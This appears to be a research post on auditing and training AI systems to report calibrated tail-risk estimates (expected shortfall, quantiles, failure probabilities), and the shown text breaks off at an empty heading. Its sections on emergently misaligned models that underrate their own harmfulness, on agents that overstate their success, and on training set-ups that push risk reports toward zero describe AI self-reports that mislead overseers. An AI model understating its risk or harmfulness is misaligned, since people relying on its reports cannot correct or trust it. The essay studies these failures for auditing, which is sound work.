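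Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, cite a proof that any bet based only on the loss and the reported ES does not work for some distributions with a finite mean, because it either favors the auditor against an accurate reporter or does not gain against some understated reports. They avoid this problem by adding assumptions, such as independent losses with a fixed distribution. The auditor then runs the bets for every plausible quantile and counts only the smallest resulting capital.

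This caution makes small errors hard to detect. Wang and Yu simulated reports that understated ES by 10%. With 500 normally distributed losses, the test for independent losses reached the $10 threshold in 43% of simulations, but with heavy-tailed losses it did so in only 4%. An agent with heavy-tailed losses could therefore understate ES by 10% with little risk of detection.

### Calibration within subgroups

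A system's reports can be right overall but too low for database tasks and too high for everything else. Multicalibration requires reports to be right within each of many groups, which may overlap. If the reports are failure probabilities, about 2% of the database tasks with a reported risk of 2% should fail, and the same match should hold for every other group and reported value.

*The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) shows that, under mild technical conditions, a single continuous quantity can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable. If it isn't elicitable, even a predictor that knows the true distributions can look miscalibrated.

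Systems A and B from the earlier counterexample show why. Both have an ES of 10 at α = 0.9, so a perfect predictor reports 10 for every task. If an auditor pools all the tasks with a reported ES of 10, half of them done by each system, the pooled losses have an ES of 14. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the reports were too low, and raising them to 14 would make every report wrong.

The problem disappears if the predictor also reports the quantile. The correct (quantile, ES) pair is (10, 10) for A and (0, 10) for B, so the auditor checks the two sets of tasks separately and finds an ES of 10 in each. Noarov and Roth prove that the quantile and ES can be multicalibrated together, and they provide an algorithm. For a single elicitable quantity, their method finds a group and a reported value where a moment check fails, and adjusts the reports there. Each adjustment lowers the average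 penalty, so the scoring function measures progress.

Multicalibration needs a lot of data when harm is rare. To see ten exceedances of a 99% quantile, an auditor needs about 1,000 runs for each combination of group and reported pair. With 20 separate groups and ten reported pairs in each, that is 200,000 runs.

### Calibration in the tail

If a system reports a full distribution, the usual check is to find where each loss falls in the distribution reported for it. A tenth of the losses should fall below the reported 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. A ten-bar histogram of these positions puts the worst tenth of outcomes into a single bar, so all the bars can be the right height even if the system is badly wrong only about the worst 0.1%.

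Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by two conditions on losses above a high threshold t. First, these losses should occur about as often as the system predicted. If it gives 2,000 tasks an average chance of 0.5% of losing more than t, about ten should do so. Second, the losses above t should be as severe as the system predicted. A tenth of them should exceed the 90% quantile that the system implied for such losses, half should exceed the median, and likewise for other quantiles.

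Both conditions are necessary. A system that reports a tenth of the true probability for every loss above t gets severity exactly right and occurrence wrong by a factor of ten. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster that gets occurrence right on average but severity wrong. In their example, the typical size of a loss varies from case to case. The forecaster knows how the sizes vary overall but not which case has which size, and it assigns them at random. Its exceedance probabilities are right on average at every threshold. But the largest losses come mostly from cases with a large typical size, and the forecaster has often assigned those cases a small one, so it greatly underestimates how far losses exceed a high threshold.

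Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, build this idea into training. They first divide the number of losses above a fixed threshold by the number that the model predicted, and combine this ratio with the severity check to get a single measure of tail miscalibration. Training then minimizes

average score + γ × tail miscalibration,

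where γ sets the weight of the second part. The true distribution minimizes both parts when there is enough data, so the extra term doesn't change the best answer for a model that can represent the truth. It matters for models that can't, because an ordinary score may accept errors in the tail in exchange for better forecasts elsewhere.

Wessel and colleagues tested this on forecasts of UK wind speeds, with models ranging from simple formulas to generative neural networks. None of the models, including the more flexible ones, was tail calibrated after ordinary training. The penalty improved calibration for extreme winds but worsened overall calibration and performance. A developer who trains a model to report AI risks might face the same trade-off and have to decide how much accuracy on ordinary failures to give up.

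### Why ten bins hide errors in small probabilities

The expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration for failure probabilities. The auditor sorts the reports into ten bins of equal width, from 0–10% to 90–100%. For each bin, the auditor takes the absolute difference between the average report and the actual failure rate. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.

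Every report below 1% falls into the first bin, where even a very large relative error adds little to the calibration error. Suppose an agent reports a failure probability of 0.01% for each of 10,000 tasks, and the true probability is 1%. At the reported rate, about one task would fail, but about 100 do. The calibration error is only 0.0099, or just under one percentage point. An agent that reports 52% when the true probability is 50% has an error about twice as large.

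Chance alone can produce a larger error. If an agent correctly reports a 50% failure probability for each of 1,000 tasks, random variation gives it an average calibration error of about 0.013. By this measure, it would usually look no better than the agent that understated its risk a hundredfold.

Errors within a bin can also cancel completely. Suppose half the tasks have a true risk of 1% and the agent reports 0.01%, while the other half have a true risk of 0.01% and the agent reports 1%. The average report and the average failure rate are both 0.505%, so the expected calibration error is zero, although every report is wrong by a factor of 100.

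The data in these examples are enough to expose the errors. An auditor can use narrower bins for small probabilities, such as 0.001–0.01%, 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1%, and divide the number of failures in each bin by the number expected from the reports. For the agent that reported 0.01% for every task, that ratio is about 100.

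## How well calibrated AI systems' risk reports are

AI agents usually overestimate their own chance of success by a lot. The ranges that language models give for unknown quantities are usually too narrow. Their probabilities for news and sports events are much better calibrated. Most of these results come from systems that weren't specifically trained to report risk, and nearly all concern outcomes far more common than the harms in a tail risk report.

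### Agents predicting their own success

Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software, to agents running on three models. A separate agent on the same model estimated the chance of success as a number from 0 to 100. It did this before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch. In a further variant, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number. The average estimates were:

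| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Three quarters through | After the work | After looking for bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates Gemini made before starting work were the furthest off, implying an average failure probability of 1% on tasks that failed 78% of the time.

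The drop in the agents' confidence during the work doesn't show that they noticed they were in trouble. For GPT and Gemini, the size of the drop had no significant relationship with the outcome. Claude's confidence fell more on tasks that went on to succeed (by 46 points) than on tasks that failed (by 38).

An auditor can correct a constant bias, but only if the estimates separate successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Before the agents started work, this chance was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After they had seen the patch, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. All three models did slightly worse with more information, but the drops are within the noise, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

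One explanation is that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On a task involving a browser's dark mode, an agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. Another agent on the same model estimated 82% after seeing a patch whose logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

Instructing agents to look for bugs lowered their average estimate of the chance of success by 12 to 15 points and roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. GPT's estimates fell equally on successes and failures, so the instruction made it more pessimistic without helping it tell the two apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but neither difference is statistically significant.

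For GPT, a simple correction reduced calibration error more than the search for bugs did. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates, which cut the error from 0.42 to 0.01. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would usually produce an error of about 0.04, so the 0.01 probably overstates how well the method works. And because GPT's estimates hardly distinguish good patches from bad ones, the corrected reports all stay close to 35% and are little better than giving the same probability every time.

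The estimates also had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of each model's actual success rate. That forecast would have received a penalty of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the lowest penalties any method achieved were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but an engineer who ignored the agents' estimates and used the success rate on similar past tasks would probably have done better.

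A second model's opinion wouldn't have helped much either. On 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the patch would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Agents are also overconfident on longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while 31% of the tasks succeeded. The calibration error at the end was 0.342, the same as the gap between average confidence and the success rate. This means that average confidence was at least as high as the success rate in every confidence bin.

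All these tasks were hard, with failure rates between 65% and 78%. If an agent can't tell hard tasks from easy ones, its estimates will tend to be too optimistic on a hard set and could be too pessimistic on tasks it almost always completes. These results therefore don't show how much to correct the estimates of an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks.

### Ratings of their own harmfulness

Two studies from 2026 asked models how harmful they are. Both used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it harmful on unrelated topics too. This gives researchers versions of the same model that differ widely in harmfulness.

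Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions of the same data. They gave each model 320 provocative prompts, drew ten answers to each, and had an AI judge score the most harmful one. Separately, they asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as harmless or harmful, without showing them any of their answers. With both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

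| Models | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Wrong trivia, then retrained | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code, then retrained | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between measured harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the models identically. The measures differed most for the retrained trivia models, which were still about as harmful as the insecure-code models but rated themselves as much less harmful. An auditor who relied on self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

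The other study had less encouraging results. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each version to predict the score from 1 to 5 that a judge would give each of its answers to 350 questions. Every version overestimated the harmfulness of its harmless answers and underestimated that of its harmful ones. Showing each version its answer beforehand improved the predictions only modestly.

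Both findings can hold because one compares whole models and the other compares single answers. Suppose 10% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's are harmful and score 5, while the rest are harmless and score 1. The average scores are then 1.4 for A and 3.4 for B. If each model predicts its own average for every question, the predictions rank the two models correctly. But A overestimates the scores of its harmless answers by 0.4 and underestimates those of its harmful ones by 3.6, while B overestimates by 2.4 and underestimates by 1.6.

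The models in this example are calibrated on average. The apparent bias comes from grouping answers by their actual score, which makes any imperfect forecaster look as though it avoids extremes. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish their result from this effect, known as regression to the mean. Grouping the answers by predicted score would be a fairer test of calibration.

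Another of their results is harder to explain away. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when they answered each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer on 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively.

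When those same three versions rated themselves on a scale, as in the GPT-4.1 study, they gave 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. This change didn't show up at all in the choice between two descriptions. I think self-ratings are therefore more useful for noticing that a model has changed than for deciding that it is safe.

None of these ratings is a probability or an expected loss. A self-rating of 0.4 doesn't predict how often a model will cause harm, so an auditor can't give it a Brier score without first using outcome data to convert it into a failure rate.

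### Forecasts of outside events

AI systems do much better at predicting news, markets and sports. In forecasting platform Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that on ForecastBench, another ongoing comparison, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then.

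The largest set of calibration results comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on a benchmark called Prophet Arena. The benchmark contained 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, divided into 72,136 yes/no questions, such as whether a particular team would win a championship. About three quarters of the events were in sports. Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.041 and GPT-5 had one of 0.042, while weaker models had errors of up to about 0.2. Market prices had an error of 0.069.

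The models saw those market prices, along with recent news, before they answered. No market quotes a price for the chance that an agent will delete a database, so this calibration may not carry over to agents' reports about their own work.

The study also can't show how the models did on rare events, because its lowest bin covers every forecast from 0 to 10%. It shows only that OpenAI's o3, for example, was almost always right in that bin. The data for a finer test may already exist, because each event has about 53 questions on average, and when only one team can win, most teams need very low probabilities. Publishing results for narrower bins would provide that test, although questions about the same championship aren't independent evidence.

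Bots in the Metaculus contests may never output very small probabilities. Most winning bots recalibrate their forecasts and then cap them at a minimum and a maximum, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*.

Forecasters seem to consistently underestimate AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026, when the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. A single surprise proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of risks that depend on it.

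### Ranges and upper quantiles

Questions about quantities test the tail more directly, because a model has to state how high or low the answer could be. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of news articles. Their intervals should have missed 10% of the answers, but the miss rate ranged from 20.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38.5% for DeepSeek v3.2.

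The models did worst on large quantities. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, that rate was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. If the same pattern holds for losses, a model's ranges would be least reliable for the largest losses.

Some of the shortfall depends on how the prompt is worded. GPT-5.4's intervals contained 75% of the answers when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, but only 68% when it gave no level. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage (the share of answers inside its intervals) from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount. In a related test of three models at confidence levels of 80%, 90% and 95%, the gap between stated and actual coverage widened as the level rose.

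That pattern was more extreme in an earlier study of small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used 500 test questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and asked for intervals at four confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking GPT-4o mini for more certainty barely changed how often its intervals contained the answer, which was 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

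Epstein and colleagues suggest that each time a model answers, it considers only some of the possibilities it could weigh and treats them as the full set. If those possibilities hold a share β of the probability, an interval meant to cover a share c of outcomes covers only βc. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level, which is close to the observed pattern. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the data don't establish that models work this way.

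When Epstein and colleagues built GPT-4o mini's intervals from the token probabilities it assigned to different answers, instead of using the intervals it stated, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the same three levels. The 99% intervals still missed the correct answer ten times as often as they should have.

They also widened the intervals by an amount calculated from questions with known answers, and coverage then came close to every stated level. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees coverage on average if the new questions resemble the old ones. But the shortage of data about the tail limits this method too. With 500 known answers, it can guarantee at most a 99.8% interval, and a 99.9% interval requires 999.

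Models don't always understate the upper tail. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models give worse forecasts for quantities that grow faster and faster and then suddenly stop. They asked the models for five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In simulated strategy games, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its forecast quality was +0.67 for the near future and −0.42 for the distant future. The same reversal appeared in 1,339 series of measles cases from US states between 1928 and 1962.

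The 90% quantile was mainly responsible. More capable models detected the growth and extrapolated it, so their upper quantiles were far above the outcome once growth stopped. In a control test with steady growth and the same kind of drop, more capable models did better. Identifying the danger did not always prevent the error. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 identified currency reform as a possible end to the hyperinflation, but still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

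Some AI harms could grow in this way, such as the bill from a process that keeps copying itself until someone notices. An auditor who asked only whether the bill would exceed $10,000 might miss the error. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into yes/no predictions about a threshold and graded them with the Brier score, more capable models did better, because that score doesn't depend on how far a forecast exceeds the threshold.

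### Where the evidence stops

The studies cover very different parts of the probability scale:

| Report | Main evidence | Most extreme level tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure of the agent's own task | 100 coding tasks, three models | Actual failure rates of 65–78% |
| Harmfulness of the model's own answers | 320 or 350 questions per model | No probabilities |
| Yes/no forecasts of outside events | 72,136 questions, 23 models | One bin for everything from 0 to 10% |
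| Intervals for future quantities | 1,000 questions, 11 models | 95% intervals, for three models |
| Intervals for rough estimates | 500 questions, small older models | 99.8% intervals |
| Quantiles of growing quantities | Games, epidemics, prices | 90% quantile |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests specialized models for forecasting numerical series, but it checks their tails only at the 10% and 90% quantiles. It recommends that future work extend to the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles.

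No published test appears to have checked whether AI systems are calibrated when they give their own failures a probability near 1 in 1,000 or lower. None of these studies asked a system for its expected shortfall (ES). The nearest evidence is the 99.8% intervals, which leave 1 in 1,000 on each side if the two tails are equal. Coverage was no better than at lower confidence levels, so roughly a third of the 500 answers fell outside the intervals, when only about one should have. Those were small models estimating facts about the world, and newer models may do better.

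The usual way of asking for probabilities rules out testing calibration on tail risks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has agents state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots also asks for a percentage between 0 and 100. With whole numbers, an agent that believes its failure probability is 0.1% has to report either 0 or 1%. Reporting 0 gives a better expected Brier score, but reporting 1% gives a better expected log score, so the report depends on the scoring rule as well as the belief. Asking for the risk as "one in how many" would avoid this.

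The true rates for such a test are available for some models. Parulekar and Liu used probabilities only for small models producing particular tokens. But the models that Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 times per harmful request can answer questions about themselves. Researchers could ask those models how often they would respond harmfully to each request, and compare the reports with the counts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the 10,000 samples would include about ten harmful responses.

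## Training models with scoring rules as rewards

Few of the systems in those studies were trained with rewards for accurate risk reports. In each round of such training, the model answers a question or attempts a task and states a probability, such as the chance that it has failed. Once the outcome is known, the model's reward is the negative of its scoring penalty. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that it produces high-reward outputs more often. Nobody has to supply correct probabilities, only outcomes.

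These experiments usually use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO samples several outputs for the same question, compares each output's reward with the group's average, and makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty from that reward. If an answer has probability s of being right and the model reports s, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s), which equals s². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its probability honestly.

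A model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The log score has the same problem, even when the model also gets 1 for a correct answer. If an honest model's answer has probability s of being right, its expected reward is s + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s), which is negative until s reaches about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, which is more than the expected reward for an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

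The RLCR experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs were removed to make many questions hard to answer. Training on correctness alone left a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, while accuracy was about the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was still high at 0.21, but lower than the untrained model's 0.40 and the correctness-only model's 0.46. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before reporting its confidence barely helped, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

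### Five proper scores compared

All strictly proper scores have the same best report, but a finite amount of training may not reach it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained one model, GPT-OSS-120B, separately with five scores and kept all the other settings the same. The model forecast news events using only articles published before a cutoff date. Training used 7,076 questions, with eight forecasts per question, and testing used another 965. The results were:

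| Training score | Calibration error | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.559 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.513 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.554 |

The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have had a Brier penalty of 0.204. All the models did better than that, including the untrained one.

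The differences between the better scores are small, and most of them come from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues ran the log and Brier conditions three times. The log-trained models had calibration errors of 0.031, 0.034 and 0.063, and the Brier-trained models had 0.059, 0.065 and 0.073. The log-trained models also had a slightly better average Brier penalty (0.1651 against 0.1662), which reverses the order in the main comparison. The Brier-trained models' forecasts still contained more information about the outcomes, and the log-trained models' forecasts still had less random variation.

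The two Beta scores show why the choice would matter more for rare risks. The weight function of Beta(8,8), which determines how heavily an error is penalized at each probability t, is concentrated near one half, and at 1% it is less than a billionth of its peak. Beta(2,8) emphasizes lower probabilities, but its weight, 72t(1 − t)⁷, peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero as t approaches zero. Its weight is smaller than the Brier score's constant weight below about 1.5%, and only 7% as large at 1 in 1,000. A score that emphasizes low probabilities on ordinary questions can therefore be a poor choice for training models to report tail risk.

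This experiment doesn't test rare risks. Even if all 7,076 training questions had concerned risks of 1 in 1,000, only about seven of the events would have happened. Turtel and colleagues also clipped reports at 0.001, so any smaller probability got the same reward as 0.001.

### Agents that predict their own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains a small agent to predict whether it will succeed at household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent makes six attempts at each task, and at every step it estimates the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. When an attempt ends, a Brier reward scores each estimate from that attempt against the final result.

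Before training, the agent had a calibration error of 0.42. Four versions of the reward reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.12, while a control that rewarded only the correct format left it at 0.43. The agent completed near 20% of tasks throughout. The paper attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. The trained agents' Brier penalties ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, the same range that constant forecasts at the success rates in these runs would have produced.

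The reports were more informative early in an attempt. Over the first three steps, the chance that a step from a success had higher confidence than a step from a failure rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Most of this gain came from recognizing hard tasks. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task showed no clear improvement. A company could use such reports to decide which tasks to delegate, but they wouldn't reliably show that a particular attempt was going wrong.

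Two of the four rewards included a small bonus that pulled reports toward 50%, to stop them from collapsing to 0 or 100%. The bonus was 0.4c(1 − c) for a reported success probability c. Adding it to the Brier reward makes the best report

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4

when p is the true probability of success. An agent certain to fail should then report a 14% chance of success. The bonus probably explains why these two versions had calibration errors of about 0.115, compared with 0.054 for the other two, which rewarded spread around the group's average instead. For rare failures the distortion would be much worse. An agent with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would get its best reward by reporting 14%.

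### How scaling rewards can drive risk reports to zero

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the group's forecasts share an outcome, this division removes the incentive for honesty that a proper score provides.

Suppose the model samples several reports of a failure probability, qᵢ, with average m and standard deviation s. The same outcome y applies to all of them, with y = 1 for a failure. If the reports are close together, a report's Brier reward minus the group's average is approximately

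2(y − m)(qᵢ − m).

If the true failure probability is p, the average of this over the possible outcomes is 2(p − m)(qᵢ − m). On average, reports above m gain when m is below p, reports below m gain when m is above p, and neither gains when m = p.

The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2|y − m|s. Dividing by it leaves (qᵢ − m)/s after a failure and −(qᵢ − m)/s otherwise. The average is now

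(2p − 1)(qᵢ − m)/s.

Because m is no longer compared with p, lower reports gain on average whenever p is below one half, even when m is already far too low, so training drives the reports toward zero. The plain distance |q − y| gives the same incentive. Replacing the Brier score with the log score doesn't help, because the division removes the differences in steepness that make a score proper.

The effect can be calculated exactly for two reports. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the model samples reports of 1% and 0.1%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the honest report has the lower expected penalty, by 0.000081. With the division, the better-scoring report gets +1 and the other gets −1. The understated report scores better whenever there is no failure, which is 99% of the time, so it averages +0.98. Adding a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero only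 weakens the effect. With a constant of 0.0001, the understated report still averages +0.32.

The problem remains when each attempt has its own outcome, as in agent training. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, 92% of groups of eight contain no failure. When the reports in such a group are near 1% and vary by half a percentage point, dividing by the tiny spread of rewards magnifies the push toward lower reports about 10,000 times. In a group with one failure, the large penalty for that attempt makes the spread much wider, so dividing by it magnifies the push toward higher reports only about three times.

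How far reports would fall in a real run also depends on the other training settings, but omitting the division is a simple remedy. Turtel and colleagues subtract the group's average but don't divide, because they want to preserve the incentives of the proper score. Damani and colleagues also omit the division, as does the live agent training in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*.

Turtel and colleagues also leave out the common penalty for moving away from the original model. When risks are rare, even a small penalty for this can outweigh the score. In one of the household agent's runs, the penalty reached about 0.0003, roughly 400 times the extra Brier penalty for reporting 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000.

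*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the Brier penalty for each possible confidence report from 0 to 100% and trains the model to lower the average penalty, weighted by the probability the model gives to each report. Because no reports are sampled, there is no group to rescale and no noise from the random choice of a report. For one Llama model, this reduced the average calibration error over five sets of questions from 0.28 to 0.11. But the best report is the nearest whole percentage, which is zero for any risk below 0.5%, so tail risks would need finer options.

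### A design for training on the joint score

The experiments so far trained models to report a single probability. A similar loop could train a language model to report a quantile v and an expected shortfall (ES) e, using the joint score as the penalty. The design below is based on the theory, not on experimental results.

The trainer would first make sure that every report is possible. ES is never below the quantile, so the model could state v and a nonnegative amount by which ES exceeds it. In the engineer's table, the honest answer would be $500 and $99,750, and the trainer would add them to get an ES of $100,250. A small minimum for e would prevent the logarithm from failing on harmless tasks.

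A missing or unreadable report also needs a penalty. Turtel and colleagues used 8 for the log score, which is larger than the penalty for the worst valid report under their clipping. For the engineer's task, the honest pair has an expected joint penalty of 11.5 when losses are in dollars, so a penalty of 8 would reward the agent for not reporting.

The agent would then do the task, and the trainer would score the report against the loss. Reinforcement learning uses only the value of the penalty, so the kink in the joint score at v is not a problem. The trainer should subtract the group's average penalty but not divide by the spread of the group's penalties. If the sampled reports differed only in v, dividing would push v toward the median loss, which is zero for most tasks. If they differed only in e, dividing would push e down toward v.

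#### Weighting rare outcomes

Trainers often add examples of a rare outcome so that a model sees enough of them. In one of the datasets from *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, 7.2% of the recorded steps came from successful shopping attempts, and balancing the data raised this to 35%. A model trained on the balanced data earns the highest average reward by reporting the balanced frequencies. To correct this, the trainer could multiply the penalties on steps from successful attempts by 0.072/0.35, or about 0.21, and those on steps from failed attempts by 0.928/0.65, or about 1.43.

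The same principle applies to rare harms. If the trainer runs an altered agent that deletes databases more often, the trainer must give each loss above the quantile the importance weight that restores its normal frequency. The trainer also needs new outcomes as the agent changes. In a second text-based environment, the success rate of the paper's agent rose from 15% to 26% during training, so its early attempts would have been a misleading guide to its later risk.

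#### Gradient noise

Most runs would push the reported ES down, and a few would push it up very hard. Let Z be the quantity from the reserve formula, v + (L − v)+/(1 − α). The derivative of the joint score with respect to log e is

1 − Z/e.

For the honest report in the engineer's table at α = 0.99, this is about 1 in a run without a deletion and −198 in a run with one. These values average out to about zero over many runs, but a batch of 256 runs has a 28% chance of containing no deletions.

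Suppose the model reports the correct quantile but only half the true ES. The derivative then averages −1, which correctly pushes the report up, but its standard deviation across runs is 28. The average is two standard errors from zero only after about 3,150 runs, which contain about 16 deletions. With importance sampling from an altered agent that deletes the database in half its runs, about 16 runs are enough.

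Many training programs cap large gradients to keep training stable, but here that would introduce a severe bias. Limiting each run's derivative to between −10 and 10 would shrink it in every run with a deletion and leave it unchanged in ordinary runs. With the quantile at $500, the reported ES would settle near $526 instead of $100,250. Larger batches and importance sampling reduce the noise without this bias.

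#### An agent that can change its own risk

An agent in training also affects the loss it reports on. The Brier penalty for an honest report, p(1 − p), is lowest when the outcome is certain, so it rewards certain failure as much as certain success. An honest joint report has an expected penalty of log ES, which falls only if the agent makes the worst outcomes less severe. That seems a better incentive, but it also favors doing nothing, so the agent would need a separate reward for completing the task. The trainer would then have to check that this reward didn't outweigh the incentive to report accurately.

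#### Learning the quantile first

Another option is to train the two numbers separately. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, do this for agents that choose actions to limit risk. They point out that the joint score isn't convex and that its gradient for each number contains extra terms that may make training unstable. With losses positive, their updates after each loss L are

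v ← v + a × (1{L > v} − (1 − α))
e ← e + b × (Z − e).

Here 1{L > v} is 1 if the loss exceeds v and 0 otherwise, and a and b are learning rates. The first update is ordinary quantile regression. The second moves e toward Z and treats v as fixed. Because a is much larger than b, v gets close to its final value before e does.

For an ES report, this removes the gradient's 1/e² factor, which makes the joint score unstable when e is small. It also works for a harmless task whose ES is zero. But the squared error behind the second update is computed in dollars, so tasks with large losses would dominate training unless the trainer rescaled the losses.

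This method depends on keeping the squared error for e out of the reward for the quantile, v. If a language model writes both numbers and gets one reward based on the sum of the two penalties, it can gain by exaggerating v, as in the failed repairs discussed earlier. The trainer would have to reward the words that state v using only the quantile penalty, and the words that state e using only the squared error. Even then, both updates would change the same model, so an error in one could affect the other.

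Luo and Delage tested their method on mazes and two simple control problems, not on language models. In the mazes, where the tail was the worst 10% of outcomes, their ES-based agents learned to take the safer path. In the control problems, they used the worst 90% and found that performance fell when they made the tail too extreme. An earlier method that used a joint score generally did poorly on these tasks, but Luo and Delage suspect this was because of how it chose actions. The comparison therefore doesn't show which approach would work better for risk reports at the 99% level.

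#### Reporting simulated losses

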